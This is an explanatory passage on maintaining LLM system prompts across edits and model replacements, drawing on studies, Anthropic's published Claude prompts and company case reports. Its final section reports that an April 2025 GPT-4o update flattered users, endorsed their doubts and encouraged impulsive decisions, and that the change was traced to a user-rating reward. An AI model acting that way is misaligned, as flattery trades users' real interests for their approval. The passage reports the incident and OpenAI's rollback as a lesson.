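Developers also add instructions that seem harmless on any task. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested such additions on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The three tasks were extracting information as JSON (a structured format that other software can read), answering from supplied text with citations, and following instructions about format. Each had 30 cases, and a case passed only if the reply met every check:

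| Cases passed out of 30 | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" system prompt | Guidance written to respect the task's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

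Adding the generic rules raised Qwen's score from 4 to 22 on extraction but lowered it from 26 to 9 on cited answers. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The checks on cited answers look only for citation markers and expected words, so some of the failures may have been correct answers without a proper citation.

An earlier version of the experiment used 50 handwritten cases and only Llama. The "improved" prompt lowered the pass rate on extraction from 100% to 90% and on cited answers from 93% to 80%, but raised it on instructions from 53% to 67%. Each change amounts to two cases. In the larger test, the effect on extraction reversed and was much larger. The later test accepts only replies that are entirely valid JSON, which probably explains why the original prompt went from passing every extraction case to passing none. Whether an edit counts as an improvement can therefore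 depend on how strict the test is.

### Retention

An average score can rise while an edit breaks cases that used to work. *Learning from Prompt itself*, whose 10% stopping rule appeared in the previous section, measures this with retention:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{cases that both the old and the new prompt solve}}{\text{cases that the old prompt solves}}$$

Suppose the retailer has 100 test messages and the old prompt handles 80 correctly. After an edit, the assistant handles 70 of those 80 correctly, plus 14 of the other 20. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but retention is 70/80, or 87.5%. The 12.5% loss exceeds the paper's limit, and the ten customers whose messages the assistant now mishandles will probably notice.

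Commey's totals give only limits on retention, the share of originally cited answers that were still cited after the rules were added. The generic rules took Qwen from 26 cited answers to 9, so retention was at most 9/26, or 35%. The same rules took Llama from 19 to 22, but the original prompt had failed on 11 cases, so up to 11 of the 22 could be new, and retention could have been anywhere from 58% to 100%.

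Retention can also fall when nothing has changed, because a model may answer the same message differently on a second run. An operator should first run the old prompt twice and measure retention between the two runs. If that is 94%, a new prompt with 90% retention has lost less than the 10% it appears to have lost. *Learning from Prompt itself* defines the measure but reports no retention values, so there is little basis for treating 10% as the right limit.

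### How developers maintain prompts

In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied how prompts change in open-source software. They started with 1,568 fairly popular Python projects and traced the prompts in each project's history up to August 2024. They found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 of the projects, an average of about five in each of those 243. They report no monthly rate. Their tool for finding prompts often picks up only fragments, so the other projects may have changed prompts too.

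Developers added to prompts more often than they cut them, with additions making up 30% of changes and removals 9%. Most edits to a prompt's content affected instructions and constraints, where additions outnumbered removals by nearly four to one. Developers rarely changed the model's role and almost never changed the basic task. Yang and colleagues' results give reason to worry about this pattern, but the study of prompt changes doesn't measure whether the longer prompts worked less well.

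Outright contradictions were rare. A language model flagged 205 suspicious edits, and the researchers confirmed 15 of them. In one, a developer cut the amount of code to generate at a time from 400 lines to 150 but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the end of the prompt. Another prompt asked for chapters that were "not short" and also included "Keep it short!"

Developers seldom recorded how they had changed a prompt. Only 204 of 931 commits (saved sets of changes) mentioned the prompt in their description, and 142 of those descriptions were as vague as "Update prompts". The other 62, about 7% of the total, gave some detail, and three of them mentioned adapting to a different technology, such as a new model.

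Tests were even rarer. The researchers tried to rerun documented changes in 101 projects and found usable tests or example inputs in only seven. The change had its intended effect in four of these, no effect in two, and an unintended effect on the reply in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the lack of usable tests or inputs in the other 94 shows that developers could rarely have calculated retention.

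These were open-source projects from the early years of building software on language models. Companies may keep better records of their private prompts, but *Prompting in the Wild* offers no evidence either way.

### What changes in Claude's published prompts

Anthropic's system prompts for its Claude apps are a public record of how a large company maintains its prompts. In *Anthropic Release Notes*, Willison (2024) described the first set, dated 12 July 2024.

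Some lines exist because the model's training data ends before an event. The prompt for Opus 5 dated 9 November 2026, on Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its page, includes an account of how Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026, with the explanation that these events came after the training data. It also directs people with eating disorders to a particular helpline because another one has closed. The launch prompt from July, on the French page, Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), lacks a sentence about the app's voice mode that was added later because the product had changed, though the model had not.

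Developers can remove such lines once a newer model has learned the facts. Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, released in February and April 2026. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, Anthropic removed a clarification about Donald Trump's presidency because the newer model's training data covered it. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the summary. The new prompt also added guidance to act before asking clarifying questions, a longer section on child safety, and rules for conversations about disordered eating.

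In September, Willison compared the prompts for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1:

| Change in Fable 5.1 | Reason |
|---|---|
| Added a ban on reproducing song lyrics, poems and book passages | None stated; Willison suspects a lawsuit by music publishers |
| Added a ban on drawing known characters, including with code | Partly stated: a character has protection of its own, so a new pose or style doesn't make it original |
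| Added an instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Stated: these words "come off as disingenuous" |
| Added an instruction to keep replies brief | Stated: to avoid overwhelming the person |
| Removed the rule about warning abusive users before ending a conversation | None stated |
| Removed rules against encouraging dependence, such as inviting people to keep talking | None stated |

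The timing supports Willison's suspicion about the lyrics, since news of the lawsuit broke within days of the new prompt. But Anthropic doesn't mention the lawsuit in the prompt, so an operator who copied the rule would have to guess its purpose.

A behaviour can continue after the line that described it disappears from the published prompt. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, it described detailed rules and attributed them to a part of its instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but the answer suggests that Anthropic had moved the rule there. Anthropic could also have trained a behaviour into the new model and deleted the line that used to produce it. The published prompts don't show which of these happened.

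Rules written for a new model's prompt are sometimes added to the prompts of older models. Willison (2025) noted that a rule in the Opus 4.5 prompt, which lets Claude insist on respect from rude users, was also added to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts on 19 November 2025. The Fable 5.1 prompt has a similar rule in place of the old warning.

The published text also doesn't include test results for individual lines. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the prompt's safety instructions than with no system prompt. That supports the instructions as a group, but it doesn't show which ones are necessary or whether the other rules have made them less effective.

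The retailer can store a reason and a few test messages with every rule in its prompt. When a courier's temporary delay ends, the retailer can find the rule about the delay and delete it. If a rule's reason still holds, the retailer can remove the rule from a test copy of the prompt and check whether the assistant still passes the tests. If it does, the rule may be unnecessary for now, but its test messages should stay in the test set.

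## Replacing the model under an unchanged prompt

Replacing the model can stop a prompt from working even when the users, their requests and the right answers stay the same. A person or an optimiser fits the prompt to one model's tendencies and mistakes, and the next model has different ones. Suppliers retire old models whether or not their customers want a new one. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report that their employer Verint, which sells customer-service software, has to replace a model about once a year.

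### Tursio's search prompts

Tursio is a search tool for business databases. An employee types a question in ordinary English, and the tool turns it into database operations such as filtering and sorting. It calls language models an average of 33 times per question. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues describe in *Prompt Migration* (2025) how their company moved Tursio from one model to another. They built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave customers a year's notice before shutting that model down in June 2025 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). The company moved Tursio to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then retired with three months' notice, and after that to GPT-4.1.

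The old prompts were short. A simplified version of one has instructions to extract filters from the question and to write column names with underscores and without quotes, followed by some worked examples.

| Model | Prompts | Regression tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | Old | 100% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Old | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Old | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | New | 100% |

Both newer models sometimes left out sorting or grouping, invented column names, or misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. GPT-4.1 also failed to sort by date when a question mentioned "last three months". GPT-4.5-preview added remarks such as "could not find", which the program reading its output couldn't interpret.

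Tripathi and colleagues trace many of these failures to a change that OpenAI describes in its guide to GPT-4.1. The model follows explicit instructions more closely than its predecessors but is less likely to infer unstated rules. GPT-4 had been inferring rules that the prompts left out. The new filter prompt therefore specifies the output format and lists eight rules. For example, the model should infer columns that the question only implies, keep the user's own wording for values, and return an empty list if there are no filters. Tursio's prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

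The new prompts' perfect score is less impressive given that the team's method is to keep editing until every test passes. The old prompts reached 100% on GPT-4-32k in a similar way. The two-point improvement on GPT-4.1 is a re-optimisation gap, but it comes from the same tests that guided the rewriting. Passing a test also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Two of the three examples printed in the new prompt turn a question about dates "between 2018 and 2009" into a filter for dates after 2018 and before 2009, which no record can satisfy.

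Regression tests cover only what customers already ask, so the team built a second set of 110 questions from hundreds of production workloads:

- Easy questions combine common operations, such as filtering, grouping and sorting.
- Moderate questions reword the easy ones, with a preference for wordings that had failed before.
- Hard questions leave an operation unstated, and include tests that broke in earlier changes of model.

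For each new model, the team runs these questions, rewrites the prompts that fail using the supplier's guide, and repeats until all 110 pass. It then runs the regression tests and adds new questions to the set if any fail. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the team says this procedure cuts the work to a couple of weeks. Some of that saving may come from the team's earlier experience. The set contains few questions that join several tables, and because it is weighted towards past failures, its pass rate doesn't estimate how often live questions succeed.

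### A customer-service prompt that carried over

Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers support staff's questions from supplied documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month. The prompt requires the model to use only those documents, reply in XML (a format that marks each part of a text with tags), and set a flag when it can't answer. Casey and colleagues ran this prompt on eleven candidate models. The team rejected both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models because they couldn't produce the XML consistently. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples of correct output.

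An LLM judge then scored the answers, and the researchers used a sample of human verdicts to correct for its mistakes. If the judge accepts a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of incorrect ones, they estimate the chance that an answer is correct as

$$\frac{t}{t+f}\ \text{if the judge accepts it, and}\quad \frac{1-t}{2-t-f}\ \text{if not}$$

On the company's own questions, *t* was about 0.91 and *f* about 0.38, so an accepted answer had a 71% chance of being correct and a rejected one 13%. These formulas assume that half of all answers are correct, which pulls every model's estimate towards 50% and probably makes the differences between models look too small.

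The table shows the change in estimated accuracy relative to Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points, and how often each model replied that it didn't know. HotpotQA is a public set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Company questions | "Don't know" | HotpotQA | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 11.7% | – | 5.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 | 4.3% | +8.2 | 8.0% |
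| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | 3.2% | +6.4 | 3.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | 2.1% | +4.8 | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | 5.3% | +3.4 | 2.5% |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 | 11.7% | −1.3 | 4.0% |

Most of the candidate models did at least as well as the old model with a prompt that wasn't written for them. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files.

The team then tried to find a better prompt for Nova 2 Lite. Changes in accuracy are now measured from Nova 2 Lite with the original prompt:

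| Prompt | Company questions | "Don't know" | HotpotQA | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 2.1% | – | 4.0% |
| Amazon's prompt optimiser | +2.5 | 1.1% | −3.3 | 2.5% |
| MIPROv2, scored by word overlap | +8.0 | 7.5% | −0.5 | 7.5% |
| MIPROv2, scored by the LLM judge | +6.6 | 6.4% | −2.2 | 6.5% |
| By hand, key instructions in capitals | +2.6 | 7.4% | +1.7 | 5.0% |
| By hand, also asking for evidence | +2.0 | 6.4% | 0.0 | 5.0% |

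MIPROv2, the DSPy optimiser, improved accuracy on the company's questions but not on HotpotQA, even though its training questions came from HotpotQA. The training mix may be part of the reason. To discourage guessing, the team gave half of the training questions the wrong documents and made "I don't know" the correct answer to them. If few of the test questions were unanswerable, the team had created a label shift, and a prompt suited to the training questions would make the model answer "I don't know" too often.

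That can't be the whole explanation, because both handwritten prompts raised refusals on the company's questions by about as much without using those examples. The rise from 2.1% to 7.5% is also only five extra refusals, if the set had 94 questions, the number that fits the percentages (the paper gives its size as 51). Verint prefers a refusal to a wrong answer, so some of the extra refusals may have been welcome. The best reading of the table is that the original prompt was hard to improve on in tests of this size.

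### Why one prompt needed rewriting and the other didn't

Tursio's old prompts also mostly carried over to GPT-4.1, where they still passed 98% of their tests. But small changes in output matter more for Tursio, because a database can't run a query that names a column it doesn't have, whereas a support agent can use an answer with unfamiliar wording.

The starting points also differed. Tursio's prompts had a perfect score on GPT-4-32k, so no new model could score higher. Verint started with Claude 3 Haiku, which left plenty of room for improvement, and a stronger model can make up for a prompt that suits it less well. Verint could also discard any candidate model on which the prompt did badly, whereas Tursio reports trying only two models, both from one supplier.

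The contents of the prompts probably account for much of the remaining difference. Tursio's prompt left sorting and implied columns to the model, while Verint's specified which sources to use, how to format the reply and when to refuse. Yang and colleagues found that requirements left out of a prompt are the most prone to large drops after an update. Neither the Tursio study nor the Verint study tested this explanation. A direct test would run a sparse and a detailed version of the same prompt on both the old model and the new one.

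### Keeping the instructions that work

Rewriting a prompt for a new model can delete instructions that the new model still needs. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, measured this on five tasks. They optimised prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo, moved them to GPT-4o, and optimised them again there with PromptAgent, which rewrites a prompt using a language model's criticism of the errors. Each figure is the average accuracy over five runs:

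| Task | Plain prompt | Old prompt, unchanged | Plain prompt, optimised | Old prompt, re-optimised | Old prompt, TRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging causes | 71.8% | 74.2% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| Identifying shapes | 54.8% | 58.2% | 79.0% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading a table | 92.9% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| Comparing sentences | 69.9% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 76.1% | 88.3% |
| Textual entailment | 79.3% | 80.3% | 80.0% | 78.7% | 87.5% |

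The unchanged old prompts beat the plain ones by one to three points. Re-optimising the old prompts made them worse on three of the five tasks. On four of the five, the re-optimised old prompt scored below a plain prompt optimised the same way, though two of those differences were small enough to be chance. Leaving a prompt alone is not always best, however, since re-optimising added 17 points on the shape-identification task.

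The last column is the researchers' own method, TRAS. After each batch of examples it works as follows:

1. A language model looks at the wrong answers and suggests what to change in the prompt.
2. It looks at the correct answers and says which parts of the prompt to keep.
3. It does both twice, and merges each pair of suggestions into one.
4. It rewrites the prompt using both sets of advice.

TRAS scored 3 to 12 points higher than ordinary re-optimisation. Most of the improvement came from the advice on what to keep, which alone raised the entailment score from 78.7% to 85.3%. A migration took about 2,800 to 9,000 model calls, slightly fewer than PromptAgent needed.

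It is less clear that the benefit came from preserving the old prompt. TRAS also beat PromptAgent by 4 to 11 points on GPT-3.5-turbo, where there was no old prompt to preserve, so it may simply be a better optimiser. Running TRAS on GPT-4o from the plain prompts would separate the two explanations, but every TRAS run reported on GPT-4o started from the old prompts. Either way, an operator should keep the unchanged prompt as a candidate and switch only if the rewritten one does better on cases that weren't used to optimise it.

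### When the base of a fine-tuned model retires

An operator who fine-tuned a model can't move that work to its replacement the way a prompted operator can at least paste in the old text. OpenAI says on its current deprecations page that fine-tuned versions shut down on the same schedule as their base models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions all shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gives the notice date as 14 October 2026, three months earlier, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less.

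Retraining on a newer OpenAI model won't be an option for most customers. Since May 2026, OpenAI has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and from 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on its self-serve platform. OpenAI lists ordinary base models as replacements for the tuned models it is retiring. If the retailer had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to handle refunds, it would have to recreate that behaviour in a prompt or use its training data to tune a model elsewhere.

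Other suppliers have different rules:

- Microsoft retires tuned models in two stages, first training and then use. Its schedule from June 2026 keeps tuned versions of GPT-4o running until October 2027, a year after the base model, and lets existing customers go on training until at least April 2027.
- AWS restricts customisation as soon as it schedules a model for retirement. Requests to the model fail after the final date, and AWS doesn't move customers to a successor automatically.
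- Google Cloud blocks new access, including tuning, one month before a model retires.

Microsoft says it allows the extra year because not every customer has time to retrain and test a replacement before the deadline. The extension only delays that work. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines has no such deadline, because it holds the weights.

The operator can reuse the material behind the tuned model with a new base model. In the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) invited new customers to bring their training data and reuse their existing OpenAI code. The retailer should therefore keep its example messages with their correct answers, the training code and settings, and a separate test set. It should also record which policy each answer followed, or it may train last year's returns window into the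 new model. While the old model still runs, the retailer can save its replies to recent messages for comparison.

Some training data can't be reused unchanged with a new base model. In the persona training by Maiya and colleagues, the small model itself generated the worse answer in each pair, so a new base model would need new pairs.

Operators who rely on prompts also have material to save. OpenAI is closing its evaluation tools and the service that stores reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, and it advises customers to move the prompts into their own code.

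### GPT-4o in April 2025

A supplier can also change a model's behaviour without retiring it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the order of events:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | Released the update |
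| Saturday 26 to Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and concluded that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed ChatGPT's system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI believes the flattery came from the training, which combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model.

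*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) contains leaked copies of the prompts from before and after the Sunday change. The old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the system prompt, but OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. A prompt edit can reduce a fault that comes from the weights, so an improvement after the edit doesn't show where the fault came from.

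The new prompt was the faster fix. OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm, but published no measurements. The model still had its learned behaviour, which the prompt could counteract but not remove. Restoring the old weights removed that behaviour, along with any improvements from the update, such as its use of fresher data. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised longer-term changes to both training and system prompts.

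OpenAI could do this because it still had the previous version and controlled which one its users received. An operator that builds on someone else's model can always edit its own prompt, but it can return to an earlier version of the model only while the supplier still offers it. The retailer can reduce the risk of an unexpected change by requesting a dated version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, instead of a name that always points to the latest one. That works until the version's shutdown date, so the retailer should test its prompt on a successor while both are still available to compare.
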